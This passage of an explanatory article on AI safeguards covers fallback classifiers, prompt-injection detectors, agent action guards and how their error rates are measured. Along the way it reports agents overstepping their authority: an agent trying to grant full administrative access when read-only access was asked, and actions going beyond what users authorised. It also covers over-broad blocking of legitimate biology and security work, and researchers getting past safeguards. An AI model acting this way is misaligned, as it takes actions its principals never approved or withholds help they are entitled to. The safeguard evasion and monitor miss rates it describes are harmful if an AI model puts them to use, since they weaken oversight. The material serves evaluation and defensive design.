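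That average does not reflect how the system treated biologists. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In cybersecurity, too, the classifiers covered a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), such a margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request, and someone who gets slightly past them may still reach only harmless material.

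Two days after the launch, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, acknowledged users' frustration and promised to make the biology and cyber classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). In September, the founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

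According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice when the model switches, and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't type can trigger a flag.

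After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the flagged message may then trigger another fallback. One false flag can therefore affect many answers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges, its errors are independent of one another, and nobody switches back. In sessions of 50 exchanges, about 2.5% of answers would come from the weaker model, 25 times the false-positive rate.

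API developers must set up fallback themselves. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between them. The fallback model needs enough capacity, because the user gets the original refusal if it is overloaded.

### The suspension and the new cyber classifier

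On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

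The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cyber classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the new classifier added little protection against this misuse. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. The classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can do the task unless its own safeguards stop it. The main benefit of the change may have been that it helped settle the dispute with the government.

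Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

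Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that acted without notifying the user. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, including designing AI chips and building training infrastructure. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description in Anthropic's system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or adjusting a small number of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

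Anthropic wanted this restriction because recent models could speed up AI development itself, and it didn't want to help the developers most willing to break its terms. After the outcry, it explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Hiding the safeguard let the company target requests more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives by its account.

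Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down other people's research. An engineer who gets poor code from Fable 5 can't tell whether the problem is hard or a safeguard has weakened the answer, and might spend days looking for the fault. The engineer also can't appeal against a flag without being told about it. Anthropic relies on such appeals to correct its classifiers, so secrecy makes it harder for the company to check its claim that there are very few false positives.

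By June 11, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

In its explanation, Anthropic implied that a visible safeguard would flag more harmless requests, but didn't say how many more. By September, it listed frontier development among the categories with the fewest false positives, which suggests that making the safeguard visible added few of them. But Anthropic refers to low false-positive rates on one page and low volumes on another. Volumes could be low because few people ask about training infrastructure, even if the classifier is often wrong about those who do.

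Visible fallbacks still disrupt research, but researchers can count them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so any answers came from the weaker Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had been hidden, testers would have attributed the weakened answers to Fable 5's own ability.

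An application can tell the user that a fallback model answered without revealing the score or exact rule that triggered the switch. The user can then report a mistake. An attacker learns that the request was flagged, but a noticeably worse answer would often have revealed that anyway.

### What the biology retuning showed

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 should now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to Opus 5. The student's question about venom is both educational and toxicological, so either model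 could end up answering it.

Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing across its products. This is a change in the number of fallbacks, and the announcement doesn't say how many of them were mistakes before or after. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were justified (the numbers are invented). At least two outcomes fit the reported fall:

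| Classifier | False fallbacks | Justified fallbacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New, if only false fallbacks disappear | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| New, if some justified ones disappear too | 110 | 40 | 150 |

In the last row, Fable 5 would answer 60 requests that the old classifier had rightly sent elsewhere. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate for either version. Anthropic rewrote the rules and training data, which makes the better outcome more likely than if it had only raised the threshold, but outsiders can't check how close it came.

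The claim also became slightly narrower in September, when Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine rather than to all biology-related fallbacks. If Anthropic measured only those requests, the figure doesn't show how much changed for working biologists, whose research questions still go to an Opus model.

### Changes since September

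Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought similar changes to cybersecurity. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, should see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. In the same announcement, it also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, and part of the fall came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Developing exploits, testing systems by attacking them and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback.

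Anthropic tested whether people could get past the new cyber safeguards, with help from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the company Gray Swan. It reports that it found no jailbreak of critical severity. This is more than it published about the biology retuning, but this finding does not provide a miss rate.

The fallback models have also changed as newer ones became more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough as a fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to new discoveries. An operator who copies this design should retest the fallback model whenever it changes, since a more capable one might need its own restrictions. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have no fallback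 for attempts to extract their reasoning, and Anthropic blocks those requests.

By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed six models, including the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, on which safety classifiers could decline requests. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model by category, or name up to three models themselves. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and developers must arrange the retry themselves for Haiku 5.5.

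### Access for verified users

When a security engineer and a criminal send the same request, an operator can tell them apart by checking who they are. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security.

Anthropic now grants these exemptions for security work through its Cyber Verification Program, which asks applicants to verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have suitable security controls. The programme used to have one level of access, but Anthropic says it now has three, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations that use the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any level, while independent researchers can get only Defense Access.

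Anthropic (2026) told a customer in a September email that it blocks ransomware development even for verified users. Customers whose approved work still triggers a flag can send the details to Anthropic for review. Without this option, a verified user would have to keep rewording legitimate requests, much as an attacker would.

Helton writes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that an earlier version of the programme approved him for dual-use security work a few days after he registered. One person's experience doesn't show how long most applicants wait or how many Anthropic turns down.

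Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic set it up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. Anthropic later offered a newer model through both programmes (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The pharmacology student could not apply alone, because the programme is for organisations, and would have to use the fallback.

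OpenAI also reserves the most dangerous abilities for people it trusts. In September, it limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to loosen safeguards for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. The main difference is that the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, whereas Anthropic passes many of them to an older model. An unverified engineer may therefore get some help from Anthropic where OpenAI would give none, but Anthropic's approach depends on the older model being safe enough.

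Verification helps most when the operator can link activity to a real person or organisation and withdraw access after misuse. It doesn't stop an insider, or a thief who takes over an approved account. This is a good reason to check applicants' security controls as well as their identity, and to keep monitoring their activity after approval.

### Data retention

To monitor users over time, an operator has to keep their conversations. Fifty requests to examine fifty companies' programs for flaws look like preparation for an attack, even though any one of them may look like routine maintenance. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with 30 days of data retention and no option for customers to have their data deleted immediately.

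Many businesses had chosen suppliers on the condition that they keep no customer data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected to the retention policy. Forrester warned that governments might be able to see data a company keeps for safety monitoring. Some evaluators also withheld private test prompts from Fable 5 so that Anthropic wouldn't store them.

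Verified security workers who need fewer restrictions may have to give up more privacy than other users, which can be a hard choice because they often handle clients' confidential code. In an earlier description of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic required participants to allow data retention, though an organisation could set up a separate workspace for this work. Cursor, a programming tool that offers Claude models, explains in *Cyber Safeguards* that choosing a cyber-verified model turns off privacy mode for that model, and that Cursor then can't honour the user's usual retention policy.

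Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. Customers store the conversations in cloud storage they control, automated checks look for misuse there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This keeps confidential material away from Anthropic's reviewers. But if the person misusing the model works for the customer, a colleague will decide what to do about it, so the arrangement depends on how well Anthropic vets its customers.

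Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic evidently considers the risk of keeping no data acceptable for these customers, at least for a while, which weakens the argument that everyone's data had to be kept for 30 days.

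## Checking agents and their tools

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. It proposes an action, the application carries it out, and the agent reads the result before proposing another. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice has no effect until someone follows it, an agent can delete files or spend money itself.

Suppose a company has an agent order food for an office party. The company's rules forbid alcohol, more than one cake and any total above $200. The agent buys wine, two cakes and enough sandwiches to bring the bill to $240. Its log contains only lines such as "Click 'Add to cart'", so a guardrail model that looks for harmful text has nothing to flag. The wine breaks a rule on its own, but detecting the other two violations requires counting the cakes and adding up the prices. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) use a similar shopping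 example in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* to argue that compliance depends on the whole sequence of actions.

### What the guardrail has to read

A guardrail for an agent may need the user's request, the tool results, the proposed action and the steps before it. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. Llama Guard's verdict on this command depends on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible.

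The guardrail can check an action before the application runs it, or check the complete record afterwards. Only the earlier check can prevent damage, but the later one has more evidence. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can do both. The guard also reports separately whether the record contains a source of risk and whether the agent did something unsafe, because an agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it has behaved well. Successful attacks can be rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of submissions to a public challenge against an email assistant achieved everything the attacker wanted.

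An operator who runs the agent's model can also read the model's internal states. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses these states to score whole records of agents' work.

### Prompt injection and its detectors

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions meant to override those of the user or operator. In indirect injection, the attacker plants such instructions in content that a tool will fetch, as in the earlier example of the calendar entry and the smart lock. Indirect injection is especially hard for agents to avoid because the user is honest and the task often requires reading outside content.

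A dedicated detector usually scores one piece of text at a time. It checks whether the text is meant to take control of the model, regardless of whether the subject is harmful. The wording is a poor guide to this, since manuals, security articles and ordinary emails are also full of instructions.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and published the code and data needed to rebuild them. One is DeBERTa-v3, a small encoder, fine-tuned on about 27,000 prompts. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security-related subjects, taken from public collections. No threshold gave any of the three detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. At its most favourable threshold, the DeBERTa detector still flagged about 23% of them.

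Adding near-miss examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but many false alarms remained on the public prompts. Operators should therefore test a detector on harmless text from their own users and documents. The researchers didn't test whether training on examples like the public prompts would help.

NotInject, a test released with the open detector InjecGuard, checks whether single words typical of attacks cause a guard to flag harmless text. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes how its developers chose words that rank much higher in attacks than in harmless text, then had a language model write harmless sentences around them. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, a difference of only four sentences,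 since each group has about 113.

By contrast, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026) reports no false alarms from its classifiers with 4 billion or more parameters on 125 harmless queries, 50 of which resembled attacks. With so few queries, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.9%.

Detectors also differ widely in recall. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that a DeBERTa-based detector missed 22% of injections and flagged 28% of harmless items. GPT-4.1, prompted to find and remove injected text, missed 0.13% and wrongly flagged 0.56%, while the older GPT-3.5 missed 16%. These figures come from the developers of the prompting method. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who don't sell guardrails, compared 33 systems in *BELLS-O* (2026) and found that the two best dedicated detectors led on prompt injection. The choice of detector therefore seems to matter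 more than whether it is a specialist or a general model.

A dedicated detector can also be fast. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its 0.6-billion-parameter guard caught 88% of English injections with a median delay of 14 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter guard caught 90% with a median delay of 72 milliseconds. The smaller guard caught 99.9% of Russian injections, but at least 27% of that test overlapped with its training data. Both tests contain only attacks, so they don't measure false alarms.

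The defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved content, mostly text with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. If the errors are independent, an agent that reads 40 harmless documents has a 90% chance of at least one false flag, so it would rarely finish its task if each flag ended it.

### Judging a proposed action

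TS-Guard, which Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) present in *ToolSafe*, judges each tool call before it runs. It is a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads the user's request, the available tools, the earlier actions and results, and the proposed call. After a short analysis, it answers three questions:

- Is the user's request harmful?
- Does the proposed call follow from an injected instruction?
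- Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

During training, TS-Guard earns a reward that falls by a third for each wrong answer:

reward = 1 − (number of wrong answers) / 3

The second question helps it recognise an ordinary-looking call that the user never asked for. The table compares it with other guards on two sets of agent records, counting controversial calls as unsafe. AgentHarm tests harmful requests from users and AgentDojo tests injections. The false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy, recall and sample counts.

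| Guard | AgentHarm recall | AgentHarm false positives | AgentDojo recall | AgentDojo false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 18% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85% | 31% | 2% | 1% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 46% | 89% | 7% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard recognise most harmful requests but miss most injected calls. Qwen3Guard's low false-positive rate on NotInject is therefore less impressive, since a guard that misses injections will rarely raise false alarms about them. GPT-4o flags injected calls but also flags most harmless ones. TS-Guard does far better on AgentDojo, which wasn't in its training data, but it flags nearly half of the harmless calls in AgentHarm. Mou and colleagues write that TS-Guard substantially reduces over-defensiveness, but this is true of only some comparisons.

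They also tested what the application should do after a flag. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Response to a flag | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56% | 27% |
| Stop the task | 1.0% | 21% |
| Return TS-Guard's analysis to the agent | 1.2% | 43% |

Returning the analysis lets the agent drop the injected step and carry on with the user's task. The system that stops tasks also runs a separate injection detector on inputs, so that detector's false alarms may have caused some of the lost tasks. But the analysis itself seems to help. In another test with a smaller agent, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating.

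### Checking a sequence against a rule

Wen and colleagues built PolicyGuardBench to test whether a guard can tell that a sequence of steps breaks a written rule. They started with 733 records of a web agent working on shopping, mapping, forum and programming sites. GPT-4o drafted rules for these records, such as not submitting a form with empty mandatory fields, and the researchers selected 2,195 of them. They paired rules with records to get about 60,000 examples, 42% of them violations. People labelled a sample, a large language model labelled the rest, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

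Wen and colleagues also trained PolicyGuard-4B, a guard model that takes the rule, the list of actions and the kind of site as input and outputs "violation" or "no violation".

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 87.6% | 22.5 ms |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 90.5% | 88.8% | 305 ms |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.6% | 87.7% | 51 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.5% | 59.5% | 165 ms |
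| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% | 0.2% | 40 ms |

PolicyGuard-4B is much faster than far larger general models and about as accurate. Llama Guard 3 scores the same as a guard that flags every example, and Llama Guard 2 scores close to one that flags none.

The top scores are also close to the limit of what the benchmark can distinguish. When people relabelled 287 examples, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, so a guard that scored 95% might only have learned to imitate the labelling model.

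About 90% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors are missed violations. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, the model's recall is about 81% and its false-positive rate is about 1.5%. The missed violations often involve cumulative limits, such as the one on cakes.

A guard that runs before each action has to judge incomplete sequences. PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy was 91% when it read only the first step and 82% when it read the first five. The researchers suggest that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading. But Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters also scored 91% on first steps, even though its low F1 on full sequences (28%) suggests that it rarely reports a violation. Most first steps are therefore probably harmless, so high accuracy on them isn't good evidence of early detection.

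In a live simulation, PolicyGuard-4B blocked 72% of the rule-breaking actions an agent proposed. The share of tasks the agent completed within the rules rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages would match 5 and 8 successes in 49 tasks, so the gain could be as small as three tasks.

A newer guard from Amazon learns from the outcomes of tool calls. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) runs the calls in test environments and uses the recorded outcomes to help decide whether each call broke the policy. Every violation in the dataset uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so the guard has to check the call's details and context. Compared with only stating the policy in the agent's prompt, the guard rejected fewer harmless calls and cut successful attacks by 40% to 44%, which means more than half of those attacks would still succeed.

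### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval, combines an injection detector with an action check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of those requests, which suggests that many clicked without reading. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several paid plans in August.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on an agent. A probe scans what tools return, such as files and web pages. If the content looks like an injection, the system adds a warning before the agent reads it, so a false alarm doesn't end the task. A separate classifier checks the agent's proposed actions in a two-stage cascade, and only the second stage writes out its reasoning.

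Anthropic's action classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in tool results therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't sway it. But if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. TS-Guard reads the tool results, which helps it trace a call to an injection but also exposes it to the injected text.

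Anthropic published these error rates for the action classifier:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised. The test has only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite shared history.

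The classifier does worse when permission is deliberately unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, a secondhand account of a stress test, reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that should have reached it.

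Auto mode can still be better than an inattentive person. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect injection. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without any safeguards, so the test can show little about how much protection auto mode adds. Neither account gives recall or false-alarm rates for the injection probe alone.

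### The delay over forty steps

Each check before an action makes the agent wait, and the waits add up. A 200-millisecond check on each of 40 steps adds 8 seconds:

added delay = number of checked steps × time per check = 40 × 0.2 = 8 seconds

The agent in the simulation by Wen and colleagues took 2.86 seconds per action, so 40 steps would take about 114 seconds and the checks would add about 8 seconds, or 7%. PolicyGuard-4B, which took 26.8 milliseconds per call there, would add about 1 second. A person waiting for each step may notice the extra 8 seconds, but the delay matters little when an agent runs overnight.

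Checking only irreversible actions reduces both delay and false alarms. Suppose 6 of the 40 steps are irreversible and the check blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, with independent errors:

| Steps checked | Delay at 200 ms per check | Chance of at least one false block |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 8 seconds | 15% |
| 6 irreversible steps | 1.2 seconds | 2.4% |

In the party example, adding wine to the basket is reversible, but paying is not. One check at payment can catch all three violations if the guard checks the whole sequence and not just the payment. The agent wastes some work before the guard stops it, but the company loses no money.

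This approach fails if the operator treats every read as harmless. Reading a web page doesn't change the page, but it can bring an injection into the agent's context, and a web request can send private data out. Results from outside sources therefore need a fast injection check, even when the action that fetched them doesn't need a policy check.

Claude Code uses fixed rules to decide which actions to check. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the action classifier, since version control lets users review the edits. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Auto mode also suspends broad user rules that would let the agent run any script unchecked.

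Long sequences also require more computation. If each step adds 500 tokens and the guard reprocesses the whole history every time, that adds up to 410,000 tokens over 40 steps. With the prompt caching described earlier, it processes only the 20,000 new tokens.

### Why operators also limit permissions

A classifier can't detect consent that the user never expressed, or identify a file's owner if the record doesn't include that information. Repeated attempts can also exploit its mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, and Anthropic then strengthened it, but the classifier still missed 7% of the test attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 would succeed 77% of the time. Claude Code therefore returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

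Permissions limit what an agent can do even when an attack goes unrecognised. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete its rows, whatever it reads or misunderstands. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only billing access and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped it, but the attempt would have failed anyway if the agent's own account couldn't grant such roles.

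Some rules also don't need a classifier. For example, a payment tool can easily reject any order above $200. A classifier is more useful for rules that require judgment, such as whether a purchase suits an office party. Wen and colleagues argue that hard-coded rules alone struggle with violations that build up over several steps.

Permissions alone aren't enough either, because all the violations in the dataset by Shang and colleagues involve permitted tools. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the system, limits the damage further, but Anthropic notes that each new ability needs configuring and that network access breaks the isolation. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

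## Measuring what the guardrail catches

Two guardrail models can have nearly the same average score and fail in very different ways. *Poly-Guard* reports F1 scores for 27 kinds of risk based on the EU's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 averaged 0.478 and the smallest Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.504. Llama Guard 2's scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.82 across the categories, while the small Llama Guard 3 stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 in all 27, roughly what random guessing would score if half the examples were unsafe. An operator could use Llama Guard 2 for its strong categories and cover the weak ones some other way, but couldn't do the same with the small Llama Guard 3 because it has no strong categories.

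### The coverage table

To find weak spots like these, an operator can list every combination of risk category, language and format that matters to the product, and test each one separately. Formats include single prompts, answers, long conversations and agent records. Each combination is a cell in the table and needs harmful examples to measure recall and harmless ones to measure the false-positive rate. Here are four cells with invented results:

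| Cell | Harmful examples missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Harmless examples flagged | False-positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English, prompts | 6 of 300 | 3.9% | 3 of 3,000 | 0.26% |
| Fraud, Swahili, prompts | 0 of 70 | 4.2% | 12 of 300 | 6.4% |
| Fraud, English, long conversations | 14 of 70 | 30% | 1 of 300 | 1.6% |
| Self-harm, Swahili, answers | 0 of 10 | 26% | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |

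The upper limits are at 95% confidence. If a guardrail really misses a share m of harmful items, the chance that it misses none of n examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

For 70 examples without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 4.2%, so a perfect score on the Swahili fraud prompts is slightly weaker evidence of a low miss rate than six misses in 300 on the English ones. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 examples without a miss. The formula assumes that the examples are independent, so it doesn't apply to 300 rewordings of the same ten requests.

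Twelve categories, five languages and three formats make 180 cells, so testing each cell with 300 harmful examples would take 54,000 examples. Few operators can build a test set that large. They can put 300 examples in the cells that matter most and 20 in each of the others. Twenty examples are too few to distinguish a 2% miss rate from a 10% one, but enough to reveal a much higher one. If a guardrail misses half of the harmful items in a cell, it will miss at least five of the 20 more than 99% of the time.

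Two people should label each example, with a third to settle disagreements, because labels are less certain than they look. The three models that labelled GuardZoo disagreed on 38% of its conversations.

Comparing two guardrails takes fewer examples if both judge the same ones. The operator can then ignore every item on which they agree. Suppose that, of 300 harmful prompts, guardrail A catches 15 that B misses, and B catches 5 that A misses. McNemar's test compares these two counts:

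(15 − 5)² / (15 + 5) = 5

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time, so A is probably better. The difference in recall is only 3.3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance if each guardrail had judged a different set of 300 prompts.

### A trial without enforcement

The coverage table uses hand-picked examples, and real users will write things it doesn't include. The next step is a trial on live traffic in which the guardrail scores every exchange and the application records the flags without acting on them, as Anthropic did for a month with its newest cascade. The trial shows how many flags to expect, how many are false, which users are flagged and how long the checks take under real load.

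It is much worse at measuring recall. Suppose a trial covers a million exchanges, and reviewers label a sample from each of three score ranges (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 18 | 90 |
| Just below it | 9,000 | 900 | 1 | 10 |
| Far below it | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

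The estimated precision is 18 / 200 = 9%, and the estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. But finding no harmful exchanges in the last 1,000 labels is consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 harmful exchanges, which would reduce recall to about 3%. The trial gives a usable figure for false flags, but the coverage table remains the better source for recall.

Running a second guardrail of a different design on the same traffic helps a little in finding what the first one misses. Reviewers can label the exchanges on which the two disagree, which will contain far more of these misses than a random sample of the same size. Reviewing disagreements won't reveal anything that both guardrails miss.

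The existing safeguards have to stay on during the trial because the new guardrail doesn't block anything, and someone should promptly review flags for severe risks. The trial also can't show how people react to being blocked. Some will reword a harmless request several times, and each attempt may cause another false flag. Enforcing the flags for a small share of users first will show these reactions before blocking affects everyone.

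### Two independent comparisons

Published comparisons can help an operator decide which guardrails to test. Artificial Analysis ran its comparison on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, which is designed to provoke false refusals. It followed each developer's documentation, published all the instructions it used and reduced every verdict to safe or unsafe. Its main score is the average F1 across the three datasets, each weighted equally, so ToxicChat doesn't dominate the score despite supplying 70% of the prompts.

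F1 also depends on how much of a dataset is harmful. Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both XSTest and ToxicChat. On XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, its F1 would be 0.86. On ToxicChat, where only about 7% are toxic, nearly half of its flags would be false and its F1 would be 0.65. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity, which are easier to apply to a product whose traffic has a different share of harmful prompts.

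Artificial Analysis measured delay by timing 450 prompts, 150 from each dataset, sent one at a time after 20 warm-up requests, so the results show delay on an otherwise idle server. It ran most of the models on its own processors but timed OpenAI's moderation service through OpenAI's public endpoint, so that figure probably includes network time. NVIDIA, the partner in this work, makes several of the guardrails tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently, and anyone can use the published instructions to check the results for the open models. The comparison covers only prompts, so it can't help readers choose a guardrail for checking outputs.

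Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 14 guardrails on 79,331 English prompts from four datasets. They ranked them by recall, arguing that a miss is worse than a false alarm. These are six of the results, with false-positive rates calculated from their published figures:

| Guardrail | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
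|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 39% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 41% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 21% |

One of the largest guardrails missed two thirds of the harmful prompts, and another missed three quarters. Qwen3Guard ranks first by recall, but it also flagged almost half of the safe prompts, too many for any product to use it that way. A guardrail that flagged every prompt would rank first by recall, and its F1 of 0.71 on this benchmark would be higher than that of eight of the 14 guardrails tested. Qwen3Guard ranks second by F1 and fifth by accuracy.

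Harsh and colleagues report a slightly positive correlation between model size and detection (0.21), although they describe it as inverse. A correlation that weak among 14 models could easily be chance. The results do show that an operator can't choose a guardrail model by size.

### Why rankings differ

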